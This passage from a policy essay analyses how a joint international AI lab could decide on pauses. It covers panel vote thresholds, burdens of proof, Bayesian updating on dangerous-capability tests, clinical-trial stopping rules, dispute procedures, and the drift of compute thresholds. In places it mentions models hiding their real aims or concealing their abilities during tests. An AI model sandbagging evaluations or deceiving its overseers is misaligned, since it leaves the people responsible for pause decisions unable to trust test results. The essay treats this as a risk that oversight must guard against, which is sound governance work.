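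P(at least k) = Σ C(7, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)⁷⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 7

where p is 0.8 or 0.2, and C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from seven. The table applies this to 1,000 models, of which 100 have crossed the threshold.

| Votes needed to certify | Missed crossings among 100 | False alarms among 900 | Missed crossings if two members always vote "not crossed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 3 | 30 | 26 |
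| Five | 15 | 4 | 67 |
| Six | 42 | Fewer than 1 | 100 |

Requiring an extra vote prevents some false alarms but causes more missed crossings. Requiring four votes is better than requiring five if a missed crossing does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a false alarm, which seems likely for any danger worth a pause clause. Requiring six is better than requiring five only if a false alarm does at least about seven times as much harm as a missed crossing.

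If crossing a threshold could lead to catastrophe, the founders might even let three of the seven panel members certify that it has been crossed. The panel would then miss fewer than one crossing in 200, but it would stop the lab for 133 of the 900 models that hadn't crossed. That is worth it if a missed crossing is more than 36 times as bad as a false alarm.

The last column matters most for a lab controlled by governments, because the ten governments would bargain over the seven seats and two of them might each appoint someone who would never vote for a pause. With those two members, the panel would miss about a quarter of crossings under a four-vote rule, instead of 3%, and could never order a pause under a six-vote rule. A high vote requirement makes sense if the panel might stop the lab too readily, but if the greater danger is political pressure to continue, it lets a small group block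 a pause.

Experts who read the same test results will also share some mistakes, just as similar measurements share errors. If shared mistakes led all seven to miss one in ten crossings, even the four-vote rule would miss about 13 in 100. Giving some members evidence from a different source, such as the lab's monitoring records, might help.

The charter must also specify whether certification requires a majority of all seven members or only of the votes cast. If four votes were always required, two absences would have the same effect as two votes against. If a majority of the votes cast were enough, three of the remaining five members could certify a crossing. The panel would then miss only about 6% of crossings, but false alarms would rise to about 52 in 900. Under this rule, members who wanted to keep the lab working would have to attend, vote and give reasons that outsiders could later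 check.

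## What should happen while the evidence is disputed?

A panel of seven experts may split four to three, and two teams of testers may get different results from the same model. For such cases the charter needs rules on three separate points:

- how strong the evidence must be before the panel finds that the model has crossed the threshold (the standard of proof)
- who loses if the evidence isn't strong enough, those who think the model has crossed or those who think it hasn't (the burden of proof)
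- whether work continues while they argue (the default presumption).

In criminal courts, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but a judge can hold a suspect before trial on much weaker evidence. A lab could similarly stop for two weeks on weak evidence and require stronger evidence for a ninety-day pause.

### Continue until shown dangerous, or stop until shown safe

The best argument for continuing until someone shows danger is that anyone can think of a danger no test has ruled out, so a lab that stopped for every doubt would never get any work done. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) accepts that not every imaginable risk deserves resources, and recommends weighing how severe and plausible a risk is and whether safeguards exist. A pause is also certain to have drawbacks, while the danger may not be real.

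The best argument for stopping work until someone shows it is safe is that the lab holds most of the evidence. If work can continue when evidence is missing, managers have a reason not to look for it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds this reasoning behind several proposals to put the burden of proof on AI developers, who know more about their models than regulators do.

People have also used demands for proof to delay action. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for better evidence helped delay regulation and protect the industries. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that if AI advances very fast and models hide their real aims, governments that wait until the risk of losing control is clear may not have enough time to prepare.

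Casper and colleagues want governments to start with regulation that produces evidence, rather than ban whatever they can't prove safe. That is reasonable for a government that knows little about what companies are doing, but a joint lab's members own the lab and can order any test they like. They mostly need to decide what work continues until the results arrive.

### How likely a crossing must be

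Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. A pause costs c whether it has or not. If the lab keeps working, it loses nothing when the model hasn't crossed and an average of L when it has. Pausing avoids that loss, so it is the better choice when

p × L > c, or p > c/L

If the loss from continuing when the danger is real (L) is 20 times the loss from pausing (c), the lab should pause whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. The earlier rule for weighing false alarms counted c only when a pause was needless, and with the same numbers it gives a threshold of 4.8%. The two rules barely differ when L is large relative to c.

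Ordinary legal standards are far too strict for deciding whether to pause. "More likely than not" means a probability above 50%, which is the right threshold only if the loss, L, is twice the cost of the pause, c. "Beyond reasonable doubt", if it means 95%, is right only if L is about 5% larger than c, and pause clauses are written for much larger losses than that.

L covers only the harm that the pause would prevent. If one crossing in a hundred would lead to a catastrophe, L is 1% of the harm from that catastrophe. An even chance that a rival will cause the same harm anyway halves L. Members can therefore agree on how bad a catastrophe would be and still disagree about L.

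A shorter pause also needs less evidence, because the lab loses less work. A two-week pause loses roughly a sixth as much as a ninety-day one. If testers can learn enough in two weeks to make a much better decision, the lab can justify a pause of that length on a suspicion that wouldn't justify a long one.

### One alarming test, then another

Suppose 5% of models at some stage of training have crossed the threshold, and a test catches 80% of those but gives a false alarm for 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 models, 50 have crossed, and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of the 135 flagged models, or about 30%, have crossed.

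The same calculation is easier to repeat with odds:

odds after a result = odds before × (chance of the result if the model has crossed ÷ chance if it hasn't)

The odds start at 1 to 19. A positive result multiplies them by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and a negative one by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The table assumes that the tests are independent and that L is 20 times c.

| Results so far | Probability of a crossing | Better choice |
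|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Either |
| One positive | 30% | Pause |
| One negative | 1% | Continue |
| Two positives | 77% | Pause |
| One positive, one negative | 9% | Pause |
| One positive, two negatives | 2% | Continue |

The lab should pause after one positive result, even though the alarm is probably false. It should stay paused even if a retest is negative, because the probability that the alarm is real would still be nearly twice the 5% at which a pause is worthwhile.

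Two tests of the same model are rarely independent, because the same errors can affect both. A model that hides its abilities in one test may also hide them in the other. If its training data included solutions to some tasks, it may do well on both tests without being very good at hacking. Testers from different teams often learned their methods in the same places, so they may make the same mistakes when trying to draw out a model's abilities.

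If the second result had a 50% chance of repeating the first and was otherwise independent, two positives would give a probability of 41% instead of 77%. If it always repeated the first, the retest would add no information. A second team should therefore use different tasks and methods, and preferably a different kind of evidence, such as monitoring records.

### Proving that a model is safe

Whoever had to prove that a model was safe would probably submit a safety case. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some researchers want safety cases to argue that the probability of catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold. The lab could use the decision rule to choose that threshold. But few developers use safety cases, those that do apply them only to some risks, and the methods are still at an early stage.

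In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare this work with safety engineering in older industries and find it inadequate. They argue that most safety cases for AI treat a system as safe to deploy because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers test too, but they trust a plane mainly because of the decisions they made throughout its design.

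The value of a negative result depends on how good the test was. In the example, a negative result lowers the probability of a crossing from 5% to about 1%. If the test caught only 30% of crossings, the probability would still be about 4%. A lab would have a stronger case if it could also show that it had filtered dangerous material out of the training data or limited what the model could reach. It would have to start collecting that evidence before training, long before any dispute.

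Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases are bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that making a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence. That may be true during development, but Greenblatt's worry seems hard to dismiss once a pause has begun, because the lab's staff would then be arguing for the conclusion they needed to end the pause. The panel should at least read an equally detailed argument that the model is dangerous.

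Its members also have to understand what they read. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but AI can now write a coherent one that nobody understands. They propose that each decision-maker sign a statement that their own understanding is sufficient, and list what they don't understand and whether it matters. Examiners could check whether each decision-maker can explain the argument, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues haven't yet tried such tests on real decision-makers. Seven experts could probably complete them within a two-week pause, but ten national delegations might not.

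### Why members can disagree about the same result

The next table shows four members who accept the same test results and agree on how reliable the tests are. They differ only in how common they thought crossings were before the tests and in how they weigh the danger against the drawbacks of a pause.

| Member | Estimate before testing | L | Would pause above | One positive | One positive, one negative | Two positives |
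|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 20c | 5% | 30%: pause | 9%: pause | 77%: pause |
| B | 5% | 3c | 33% | 30%: continue | 9%: continue | 77%: pause |
| C | 0.5% | 20c | 5% | 4%: continue | 0.9%: continue | 24%: pause |
| D | 0.5% | 100c | 1% | 4%: pause | 0.9%: continue | 24%: pause |

After one positive result, the four members split evenly on whether to pause, even though all are honest and do the arithmetic correctly. B and C both want to continue, but B thinks the losses from a pause are too large, while C thinks the alarm is probably false. All four favor a pause after a second positive result, but only A does if the second result is negative.

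Governments may disagree over c and L because they value safety, money and their position against rivals differently, and arguing about the test won't settle that. The founders should therefore agree on the ratio c/L when they write the charter and leave the panel to estimate only p. The council could change the ratio for future models, but not for one already under test. Panel members could also write down their estimates before each test, because after an unwelcome result they might wrongly believe they had always thought crossings were rare.

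### Testing the same model repeatedly

A lab would test a model several times during training, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. Medical researchers face the same problem when they check a trial's results before it ends. They normally accept a 5% risk of concluding that a useless treatment works. If they check five times and apply the 5% standard each time, the risk rises to about 14%, according to *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives a figure of 19% for ten checks.

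Five independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). The figure for trials is lower because each check includes the patients from earlier checks, so the results tend to agree. A lab that used new tasks each time would be closer to having independent tests. With the 10% false-alarm rate in the example, five independent tests would flag about 41% of safe models at least once.

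Trials deal with this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. The table from *Sequential methods and trial protocols* shows three common stopping boundaries for five checks, given as p-values in percent. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. Researchers consider stopping when it falls below the boundary.

| Boundary | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Check 4 | Check 5 |
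|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% | 1.58% |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 0.0005% | 0.13% | 0.85% | 2.28% | 4.17% |
| Haybittle–Peto | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% |

Pocock's boundary is equally strict throughout. The other two make it very hard to stop early, when a few unusual patients can still change the result. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) explains that newer methods also let researchers change the timing of the checks while still controlling the overall risk.

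Fixed checks don't suit a lab that monitors its models continuously. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) describes tests that remain valid under continuous monitoring. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. In the lab example, each positive result multiplies the score by 8 and each negative one by about 0.22. A safe model tests positive 10% of the time, so its average multiplier is 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 0.22, or about 1. The chance that its score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, or 5%, however often the lab tests it. Two positives in a row raise the score from 1 to 64, which passes 20, but with a negative between them it reaches only about 14.

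Waiting for a score of 20 would be a mistake, though. If 5% of models have crossed, a model that scores 20 has about a 51% chance of having crossed, and the lab should have paused at 5%. A lab could easily confuse a 5% chance of a false alarm with a 5% chance of a crossing, and it would then continue until a crossing was more likely than not.

The strict boundaries in medicine are meant for stopping a trial because the treatment works. The US drug regulator's draft guidance, *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2024), notes that researchers usually require less proof to stop a trial for harm. A pause clause should follow the rules for harm, even though this means accepting more false alarms.

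Early stopping also tends to exaggerate effects, because trials are more likely to stop when luck has made the effect look large. In a simulation in *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, the true effect of a treatment was 0.35, but the average estimate in trials that found a significant effect was 0.53. For the same reason, the test that starts a pause will tend to exaggerate the danger, and a retest will tend to look better even if the model really has crossed the threshold. The panel should expect some improvement and not treat it as a sign that the alarm was false.

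### When doctors overrule their own boundary

A committee of outside experts usually watches the results of a large clinical trial. Ciolino and colleagues advise these committees to treat stopping boundaries as guidance and to consider everything else they know about the trial. In the lecture *Interim Boundaries or Guidelines* (2022), Wittes, a statistician who has served on many such committees, gives examples of what can happen.

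The CURE trial tested whether adding the drug clopidogrel to aspirin helped heart patients. Two thirds of the way through, the benefit had passed the boundary for stopping early. But seven patients on clopidogrel had bled inside the skull, compared with one on aspirin alone, and the trial had only three months left, so the committee let it finish. By the end, the benefit was even clearer, and the difference in these bleeds was much less worrying, at seven to five.

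In two trials of aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, the committee instead followed its rule exactly, which was to stop if both trials had less than a 20% chance of success, calculated from their combined data. The chances were 0% and 12%, and the company ended both trials. But one trial had been going badly and the other well, and the better one had a 59% chance of success on its own data. The regulator later wrote that it would have been better not to stop. Even so, patients may not have lost much because of the rule. The drug reached the market in 2021 amid fierce argument about whether it worked, and its maker discontinued it in 2024.

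Committees have also stopped trials when no boundary required it. Wittes mentions N-MOmentum, which tested a treatment for a rare disease whose attacks leave permanent damage. Departures from the boundaries in both directions suggest that committees are using information and not just giving in to pressure, although a few cases from one lecture can't show how often that happens.

These examples support giving a lab's expert panel some freedom, but they only weakly support giving member states the same freedom. Members of medical committees aren't supposed to have a financial interest in the result, while a member state may have a great deal to lose from a pause. The committees also only make recommendations, and the trial's sponsor decides. A lab that copied this arrangement would give the final decision back to the people who wanted to continue.

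The FDA guidance has two features worth copying. A committee can recommend suspending a trial until a particular uncertainty is resolved, without deciding whether the treatment is harmful. In trials too short for ordinary meetings, researchers can plan a pause before each dose increase. A lab whose training runs last a week could schedule its checkpoints the same way.

### Stopping first and deciding later

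International law has procedures for acting before the facts are settled. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, a country normally needs sufficient scientific evidence to keep out another's products. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a country to restrict imports provisionally, based on what it does know, but it must look for the missing information and review the restriction within a reasonable time. *SPS Provisional Measures* (Lang, 2008) follows the WTO's appeal judges in calling this an exemption. Prevost (2005) describes the article's conditions as strict but realistic, and as a guard against countries that use precaution to protect their own farmers.

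Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires countries to review provisional measures only "within a reasonable period of time", which is too vague. In 2003 the European Union provisionally banned meat from cattle treated with any of five growth hormones. The ban was still provisional when the appeal judges ruled on it five years later, and they didn't decide whether Article 5.7 allowed it. A joint lab's charter should state the time limit for a provisional pause in days.

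International courts can also order a country to stop something before deciding who is right. The International Court of Justice looks mainly at whether the claimed right is plausible and whether waiting could cause irreparable harm. In 1999 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to halt Japan's experimental fishing for southern bluefin tuna. The judges said they couldn't settle the scientific dispute, but they restricted the fishing to prevent further damage to the stock. About a year later, a separate tribunal decided it had no power to hear the case and lifted the order.

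Such orders work only if someone obeys them. In March 1999 the International Court of Justice took about a day to order the United States to delay the execution of a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. Arizona executed him anyway, on the day of the order. The court did not confirm until 2001 that such orders are binding. A lab's operator should therefore have standing instructions for disputes as well as for certified crossings.

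### A two-week dispute procedure

A charter could combine these ideas into a procedure that starts when someone contests the panel's forty-eight-hour finding. The lab's director could contest a finding that the model had crossed the threshold, and any two panel members could contest a finding that it hadn't.

1. **Interim pause (day 0).** The operator stops the affected work, or keeps it stopped. The objectors only have to explain in writing why a crossing is plausible.
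2. **Retest (days 1–10).** A second team, which had no part in the original test, uses different tasks. It records its method in advance, and every result counts.
3. **Written arguments (day 12).** The lab submits its safety case, and the objectors submit the best argument that the model is dangerous.
4. **Finding (day 14).** Each panel member publishes a probability and the reasons for it, including those who disagree with the majority. The lab can keep dangerous details secret.
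5. **Final decision (day 14).** If the median probability is above the standard in the charter, such as 5%, the ninety-day pause begins. Otherwise work resumes.

With seven members, the median is above 5% only if at least four of them put the probability above 5%. The burden of proof starts with the objectors, who have to show that there is something to investigate. By day 14 it has moved to those who want to continue, who need a low enough probability. If the panel makes no finding, the charter could extend the pause for catastrophic dangers and let it end for moderate ones.

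Consider the model that completed 52 of 100 hacking tasks, four of them after a tester had restarted a crashed machine. The second team sets 100 new tasks without any restarts, and the model completes 45. If the first result counts as an ordinary positive, the probability is about 9%, and the ninety-day pause begins. But with four tasks in doubt, that result is weak evidence. If the panel multiplies the odds by 4 instead of 8, the probability is about 4.5%, and work resumes. The panel would have to defend that choice in its published reasons, and outsiders could compare it with how the panel had treated earlier doubtful results.

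### How each side could abuse it

People who want to continue could keep ordering retests until one came out well. If a test catches 80% of crossings, five independent retests of a model that has crossed have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of producing at least one negative result. The second team therefore has to record its plans and count every result. The lab could also submit thousands of pages of AI-written argument on day 12, so the charter should limit the length of submissions. If the pause ended whenever the panel failed to reach a finding, members friendly to the lab could end it by blocking one.

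People who want to stop the lab could start one dispute after another. At two weeks each, 26 disputes would fill a year. A member with a rival programme might find this much easier than winning a vote, and a member that held secret evidence could prolong the uncertainty by refusing to share it. The charter could allow one interim pause for each model and require new evidence for any further pause. It could also let the panel suspend the right to object for anyone who had misused it, and ignore evidence that the objectors wouldn't show to members with security clearance.

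The founders should probably tolerate needless objections more readily than a missed crossing. If a missed crossing does 20 times as much harm as a ninety-day pause, it does as much harm as nearly 130 needless two-week pauses. But that many pauses would stop all work for about five years, and the members would stop funding the lab long before then.

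## How do fixed thresholds age, and who may change them?

A panel can settle a dispute correctly and still apply the wrong threshold, because the founders may have chosen it years earlier. Since then, developers will have learned to do more with the same computing power, and testers may have found dangers that the charter doesn't list.

### How far a compute limit drifts

If the training compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, then after t months a limit of L FLOP admits models that would once have needed

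L × 2^(t/h)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate of eight months for h. At that rate, three years after the founders set a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the lab could stay within it and still train models that would have required about 23 times as much compute at the start (10²⁶ × 2^4.5, or about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP).

The latest estimate is a little slower. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four earlier estimates and gets a halving time of about nine months, with a range of roughly four to twenty months. The main estimate of the four measures the compute needed to run a model, not to train it, so the result is only a rough guide for a limit on training.

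Other estimates put the rate higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls 3.5-fold each year, based on how long a task models can complete. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a rough guess of about tenfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be much higher, based on the models that reach each level of capability with the least compute. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development.

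| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | What 10²⁶ FLOP would admit after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5-fold | 9 months | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 2.3 × 10²⁷ |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months | 4.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10²⁹ |
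| MIRI | 60-fold | 2 months | 2 × 10³¹ |

Epoch AI gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Over three years, that range compounds to anywhere from 8 × 10²⁶ to about 10³¹, so founders couldn't choose a reliable correction in advance.

A compute limit might also slow the efficiency gains that make it outdated. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that much of the past gain came from growing compute budgets, because some methods save more at larger scales. Epoch AI describes one of the paper's comparisons, in which replacing an older design with the Transformer (the design behind most current language models) made training 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If this pattern holds, a lab that stopped enlarging its training runs would gain less from new methods. But the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, one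 hundred-millionth of the limit in the example. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

### Capability that comes after pretraining

Developers now get more of a model's ability from post-training. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. A compute limit set between the two amounts would have stopped the older, weaker model and allowed the newer one.

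The same page reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, cites an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another invention of that size would make a limit of 10²⁶ as permissive as a limit of 7 × 10²⁶ had been, perhaps with little warning.

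Drafters can include post-training in the count, though Scholefield and colleagues found that researchers disagree on this. The MIRI draft includes it and sets a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained above the draft's main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone could download many of them, so the treaty can't prevent their use but might prevent large improvements to them.

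Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, creates another gap in a compute limit. According to Epoch AI, an early example kept 97% of the larger model's ability with about 3% of its training compute. A lab could therefore stay under the limit by copying a model that exceeded it, unless the charter also counts the compute used to train the larger model.

### The American and European thresholds

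President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and let the Secretary of Commerce revise the number. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Epoch AI's list of models up to about mid-2025 has only two above 10²⁶, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and, much less certainly, Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Both came out after the revocation, so a change of president ended the threshold before it had much time to become outdated.

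The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has lasted longer. Epoch AI had identified 33 public models above it by about mid-2025. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and that France and Germany had pressed it to do so to ease the burden on local companies by raising the number. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for developers to contest the 'systemic' label. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a change by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

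France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold, but developers can reach a given level of danger with less compute each year, which is a reason to lower it. The right direction depends on what the threshold is for. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models has to rise as developers train larger ones, because otherwise, as Epoch AI points out, regulators will have to deal with a large number of models. One meant to mark a fixed level of danger has to fall. A pause clause needs a threshold that marks danger, so a joint lab that copied its number from a disclosure law, or updated it in step with one, could move it the wrong way.

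Released models have also passed the limits proposed for joint labs in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4, at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was already above the 10²⁴ limit for MAGIC and just below the 2.5 × 10²⁵ ceiling that Bilge's treaty would set for everyone. By Epoch AI's estimates, at least eleven released models have since passed Bilge's ceiling, including Grok-3 at 18 times the limit. None of them caused a catastrophe, so the ceiling now looks lower than the direct dangers of 2024's models required. Its supporters can reply that they wanted a wide margin, and that those models helped companies build more dangerous ones.

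### Dangers that nobody listed

A list of dangerous capabilities can be incomplete from the start, and it also becomes outdated because a model's abilities can grow after the lab has tested it. The MIRI draft warns that a new way of prompting an old model could make it much better at a critical task without further training. The lab would miss this if its charter required tests only during training, so it should retest its older models whenever testers learn better methods.

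The Chemical Weapons Convention covers unlisted dangers by banning the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. It separately lists particular chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. The nerve agents known as Novichoks weren't on the list when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, but using one as a weapon was still illegal. In November 2019, member states agreed to add them to the list, and the change took effect in June 2020.

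A lab's charter could similarly let its expert panel order a pause for an unlisted danger if the danger was at least as serious as those on the list. That would give the panel more discretion, so the charter could limit such a pause to a few weeks while the panel wrote a proper test. The 27 months between the attack and the new listing would be far too long for a lab.

### Five ways to update a number

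| Method | What changes the threshold | What happens if members can't agree |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty amendment | Governments agree on a new text and ratify it | The old number stays |
| Scheduled expiry | The number lapses on a set date unless members renew it | A fallback in the charter applies |
| Self-adjusting formula | A calculation | The number keeps moving |
| Technical body | Experts choose a new number | The experts' number applies, unless members can veto it |
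| Binding adjustment | A large majority of members votes for it | The old number stays |

Amending the agreement is probably too slow a way to update a fixed threshold. Governments have never amended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty, as the MIRI draft notes. They have relied on regular reviews or new treaties. A fixed compute limit also admits more capable models every year, so members who want a looser limit only have to prevent a change.

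When a threshold expires on a schedule, what applies afterward determines who benefits from a deadlock. Suppose a compute limit expires each year unless seven of the lab's ten members vote to renew it. Any four members can then block renewal, which abolishes the limit if nothing replaces it but tightens it if the limit falls to a tenth of its old value.

A formula can lower the compute limit without a vote, but the charter must specify how fast. If the limit starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and halves every eight months, it falls to about 4.4 × 10²⁴ after three years. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, the limit should by then be 10²³, so the formula's limit is 44 times too high. If the compute needed falls only twofold a year, the formula's limit is nearly three times too strict. The charter could instead require experts to measure the rate each year. But some trends fitted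 to a few models imply that the compute needed falls 30,000-fold a year, so the charter would need to cap how far the limit could move at once.

A falling limit also becomes harder to enforce. MIRI would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which its *Summary* compares to a well-funded university lab's computing cluster. If efficiency triples every year, as MIRI's draft treaty assumes, less than one H100 could do the same work after three years. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that compute limits would probably become unworkable if someone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. Lowering the limit would no longer help, because inspectors can't watch every computer.

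### What the Montreal Protocol lets a vote change

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members can change the reduction schedules for chemicals already on its lists by an "adjustment", which binds every member without new ratification. They first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice.

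Members used this to respond quickly to new science. The original treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 turned that into an almost complete phase-out by 1996.

Adding a new chemical to the controls is harder because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members used one in 2016 to add HFCs, which warm the climate but don't damage the ozone layer. A lab that copied the whole system could lower a threshold on its hacking test by a vote but might need years to add a test for a danger its founders had missed. Its adjustment procedure should therefore cover adding tests as well as changing thresholds.

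The protocol's double majority would also be useful in a lab. A change could require a majority of the members that host data centres and a majority of those that don't, so neither group could impose a threshold on the other. But the rule would make thresholds harder to tighten as well as to loosen, and six months' notice is too long for an urgent change.

### How MIRI's draft treaty would revise its limits

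*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors it above 10²². Besides the thirty-day emergency changes described earlier, it provides for three slower kinds of revision:

- The technical body can propose lasting changes to the limits, subject to an American or Chinese veto.
- The executive council can amend the treaty itself if its members all agree.
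- All the parties meet every three years to review how the treaty is working.

To choose new limits, the technical body would test models trained within the existing ones to see what a given amount of compute could now achieve. The treaty would also try to slow the rate at which limits become outdated by restricting research that would make training much more efficient and allowing monitored runs to use only methods on an approved list.

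MIRI sees the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits, but it also protects members who don't want to tighten them. Someone could also misuse the emergency power by citing a security risk to justify raising a limit when a rival was about to get ahead.

MIRI admits that other ways of building AI might need far less compute, and that its draft treaty "would not be robust to their success". It also acknowledges that methods that get more from a model while it works on a task could weaken the treaty's limits on training. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, adds that dangerous uses of these methods might still need large groups of chips, which inspectors would already be watching.

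### The power to move a threshold

Suppose a model completes 52 of 100 hacking tasks and the threshold for a pause is 50. Members who lack the votes to override the pause could instead raise the threshold to 60. That would lift the pause just as an override would, though it might look like a technical correction.

The best argument for making thresholds hard to change is that members can nearly always find a reasonable explanation for relaxing them. Congress had one when it raised its maximum deficit in 1987 because the original limit had become painful, and so did Anthropic when it relaxed its security standard in the month it had to meet it.

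But members may start to ignore a threshold that nobody can change. If the lab kept stopping for models that everyone considered harmless, members would lose respect for the rule and might not follow it when a model was dangerous. Argentina kept its fixed exchange rate until it could no longer bear the consequences, and then abandoned the system. A fixed threshold can also fail without anyone breaking it. For example, as training becomes more efficient, the lab could build a dangerous model without reaching a compute limit.

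The second argument seems stronger for compute thresholds, because a number that is right today will almost certainly be wrong in three years. The case for change is weaker for capability tests, because a model that can break into a power grid is dangerous however little compute it took to train. But these tests may still need to change, since the danger falls if the grid's owners fix the flaws.

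### Easy to tighten, hard to loosen

One answer is to make thresholds easier to tighten than to loosen. In the ten-member lab, lowering a threshold might take six votes and raising it eight.

If members always accept a lower threshold and never a higher one, temporary mistakes can become permanent. Suppose experts review a threshold every year for five years and the right number never changes. Each review is equally likely to recommend half the right number, the right number or twice the right number. The threshold then has an 87% chance (1 − (2/3)⁵) of ending up at half what it should be.

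An error of that size matters little for a compute limit, because eight months of progress could cancel it. But repeatedly tightening the threshold on a hacking test could eventually stop the lab over models that pose little danger. The charter could therefore make each tightening expire after a year unless the expert panel confirms it with current evidence.

Members could also loosen a rule without changing its number, for example by leaving post-training out of the compute count or giving testers fewer attempts. MIRI's draft guards against one such trick, using less precise arithmetic to make an operation count look smaller. As a broader safeguard, the lab could apply any proposed rule to its last twenty models. If the new rule would have let through even one model that the old rule stopped, the change would need the eight votes required for loosening.

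### No change while a crossing is under review

A charter could also forbid changes to a threshold while the panel is deciding whether a model has crossed it. That would stop members from raising the threshold from 50 to 60 after seeing a score of 52, but they may anticipate the crossing and raise it beforehand. In the earlier design with two thresholds, members could have five weeks between the report and the pause, which is enough time to vote for a higher threshold.

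Under a complete freeze, the panel couldn't add a test if testers discovered during the review that the model could do something much worse than hacking. A member that wanted to keep an outdated threshold could also prevent any change by starting one dispute after another.

It would be better to block only increases in the threshold, and only for models whose training began before the vote. But if a training run takes a week, members could raise the threshold and train a nearly identical model the week after. The charter therefore also needs a delay before a higher threshold takes effect, and the Montreal Protocol's six months would be long enough to make this trick unattractive.

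The table combines these safeguards.

| Change | Who decides | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Lower a threshold or add a test | The expert panel, unless seven of the ten members reject the change | At once, to every model, for one year unless the panel confirms it |
| Raise a threshold or loosen how testers count | Eight members, with the panel's agreement | After six months, to models whose training starts after that |
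| Change these rules | All the members, by treaty amendment | After ratification |

Under these rules, the panel could respond to a sudden 7.2-fold gain in training efficiency by lowering a limit from 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP the same day. Four members would be enough to protect that decision. If the panel later found it had overreacted, it could let the lower limit expire.

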